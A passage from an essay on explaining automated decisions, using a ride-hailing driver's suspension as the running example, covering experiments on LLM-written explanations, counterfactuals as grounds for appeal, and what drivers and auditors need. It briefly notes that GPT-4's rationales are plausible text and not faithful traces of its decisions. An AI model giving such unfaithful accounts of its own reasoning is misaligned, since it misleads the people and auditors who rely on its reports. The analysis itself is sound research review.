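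The high share of people who found SHAPstories convincing is less impressive given how GPT-4 was prompted to write them. The researchers asked it for a "plausible, fluent story" of at most eight sentences, ending with a summary. They chose the length limit and the summary partly because these can make a story more persuasive. They also told GPT-4 whether the model's prediction was correct, which a lender can't know when it writes to an applicant.

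### Were the explanations faithful?

| Experiment | What people read | Known to be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Lane and colleagues | GPT-4's rationale for its own recommendation | No. The researchers describe it as plausible text and not a trace of how the model decided |
| Marusich and colleagues | GPT-4o's reasons, written after its prediction | No, and the text came too late to affect the prediction |
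| Belton and colleagues | A description of a simple algorithm | Largely, because the researchers built the algorithm |
| Dublin study, in ResponseSource | An account of AI in an imagined court case | There was no real decision to compare it with |
| *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* | A story based on SHAP values | Only as far as the SHAP values were, and if GPT-4 reported them correctly |

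The experiments on reviewers therefore provide little evidence about how people would respond to explanations that had passed a reset test. Only the FCA experiment used a rule that the researchers knew, and judgement was worse when explanations gave more detail about that rule, so even a faithful explanation can fail to help its reader.

None of the five experiments gave people a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one for the same decision. This comparison would be easy to make with a rule as simple as the driver's score. Some reviewers would read that cancellations caused a suspension and others that complaints did, and the researchers would count how many wrongful suspensions each group caught. Until someone does this, it isn't safe to assume reviewers would notice the difference. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment on misinformation in which deceptive explanations changed people's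 beliefs more often than honest ones.

### Counterfactuals as grounds for an appeal

"You would have kept your account if you had cancelled less" is easy to understand, and many researchers hoped that such statements would help people contest decisions. In their August 2026 paper, Huang and Grote argue that a counterfactual explanation on its own is a weak basis for doing so. Their argument has roughly six steps:

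1. To contest a decision, a person needs evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review.
2. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and most of them reveal no error.
3. The useful ones often involve things the person can't change, such as race, while advice about future applications has to involve things they can. A single counterfactual therefore can't serve both purposes.
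4. The organisation may not want the person to find an error, so it has a reason to pick an unhelpful counterfactual.
5. Even a helpful one may mean nothing to someone without the right background knowledge.
6. Some errors are easier to find in other ways.

For the fifth step, they imagine a man called Yaojun. A hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue and would not be if he weren't vegan. The pattern makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so it doesn't apply to him. He can use the counterfactual to object only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected.

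The sixth step concerns mistakes such as an out-of-date debt figure in a mortgage application. A counterfactual about the applicant's debts might reveal the mistake, but one about her savings wouldn't. The bank would do better to show her the data and ask whether it is correct.

Huang and Grote also point out that the number of counterfactuals grows quickly with the number of protected characteristics. A non-white woman rejected by an employer might have got an interview as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing every combination of characteristics. With one alternative value for each, there are 7 combinations for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. This seems less serious than the other problems, since software can run 1,023 replays of a simple rule almost instantly and report only those that changed the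 outcome. Someone other than the employer would have to confirm that the report was complete.

Most of the argument is convincing, but it applies to a single counterfactual that the organisation has chosen. Huang and Grote propose to fix this by letting people ask their own questions. Suppose the platform lets the driver with a score of 0.75 try three changes to their record.

| Driver's question | Score | Result |
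|---|---|---|
| What if nobody had complained? | 0.69 | Suspended |
| What if my cancellations had been 0.7 instead of 0.9? | 0.65 | Suspended |
| What if my location mismatch had been 0.2 instead of 0.8? | 0.57 | Not suspended |

If the driver's phone was faulty that month, the driver can use a repair receipt and the third answer to make a good case for a review. From the first two answers, the driver knows not to base the appeal on complaints or a few disputed cancellations.

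The number of questions has to be limited, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote therefore suggest publishing which features the model relies on most, and giving people a case worker who knows the model, the field and earlier appeals. They acknowledge that this costs money, may expose trade secrets, and could help already privileged people game the system.

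The repair also depends on honest answers, so an auditor would have to check that drivers are questioning the same model that suspended them.

### The case for giving reasons

Most of the discouraging results from these experiments concern whether explanations make reviewers more accurate. Organisations have other good reasons to explain their decisions, so these results alone don't justify stopping.

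One reason to explain decisions is respect. A platform that takes away a driver's income without giving a reason treats the driver as a problem to remove, when the driver may have a good answer. People seem to care a great deal about being respected. In the Dublin study, feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes the ability to contest decisions about oneself. People also plan their lives around rules, which they can't do if they don't know why they were refused.

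An explanation also gives people grounds for an appeal. A driver who is told only that their account has been closed has no figure to check or dispute. If the platform adds that they cancelled 18 per cent of their trips, they can compare the figure with their own records, and can object if it is wrong or if colleagues who cancel more are still working. Even a false reason commits the platform to a statement that a court or an auditor can later test.

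The duty to explain may also make the organisation decide more carefully. A manager who has to write down a reason before suspending someone may realise that there isn't a good one. Developers who know that every refusal needs a reason may choose a rule they can defend. None of the experiments above measured this effect, and it can fail if people with a financial interest in the outcome don't look at the reasons, as Chan's loan officers show. It would probably work best if the organisation had to give reasons before the decision took effect and a regulator replayed a sample of them.

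Critics of a right to explanation reply that it holds software to a higher standard than human officials. Some would rather have independent institutions establish that a system is safe, as they do for medicines. Huang and Grote object that this leaves individuals with no role. Certifying that a system is right 95 per cent of the time doesn't help a driver whose case it gets wrong.

All of these arguments depend on the reasons being true, or on somebody finding out if they aren't. A driver may feel just as respected, and be just as willing to drop an appeal, when the reasons in the letter are false.

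### What the driver and the auditor each need

Suppose the driver with a score of 0.75 has also failed the photo check, so that each rule was enough for suspension. The platform could write:

> We suspended your account on 3 June for two separate reasons. You failed the photo check on 2 June, and your score was 0.75, over the limit of 0.6. To keep your account, you would have needed both to pass the check and to have a score within the limit. A cancellation level below 0.6 (yours was 0.9) or a location mismatch below 0.3 (yours was 0.8) would have lowered your score enough. We have attached the photo, the trips we counted as cancelled, and the times when your phone was not where we expected. If you reply by 17 June to tell us that anything is wrong, a member of staff will review the decision.

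This letter gives the driver the two grounds for the suspension, the changes that would have mattered, and the data to check. It leaves out the weights and the complaints, which made no difference to the outcome. The driver could ask for them, but the FCA results suggest that putting everything in the first letter might make errors harder to see.

An auditor shouldn't rely on the letter at all, except as the thing to test.

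| | Driver | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The trips, times and photo behind the decision | The values the software read, when it calculated them, and a second source to compare them with |
| Rule | Each ground for the suspension, and what would have prevented it | The exact version, with weights, thresholds and a record of which rules ran |
| Testing | A few questions about their own case, with help if needed | Unlimited replays, including changes to signals that the letter doesn't mention |
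| Other people | Whether the same limits apply to everyone | A complete list of suspensions, from which to draw a sample |
| Follow-up | A deadline and a person with the authority to reverse the decision | The authority to make the platform correct its letters or its rule |

It is unreasonable to expect a driver to judge from one letter whether a model is reliable, because showing that is the organisation's job. A platform that sends drivers hundreds of pages of technical documents hasn't met its duty to them or to reviewers.

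The driver and the auditor can also find different errors. The driver may be the only one who knows that a passenger asked to cancel a trip or that the phone had a cracked antenna, which no replay would reveal. The auditor can discover that location readings are too high for everyone who works among tall buildings, which a driver with one file can't see. Platforms should therefore pass the results of drivers' appeals to the auditor. If 40 drivers from the same district dispute their location readings, the auditor has a good reason to test the location software.
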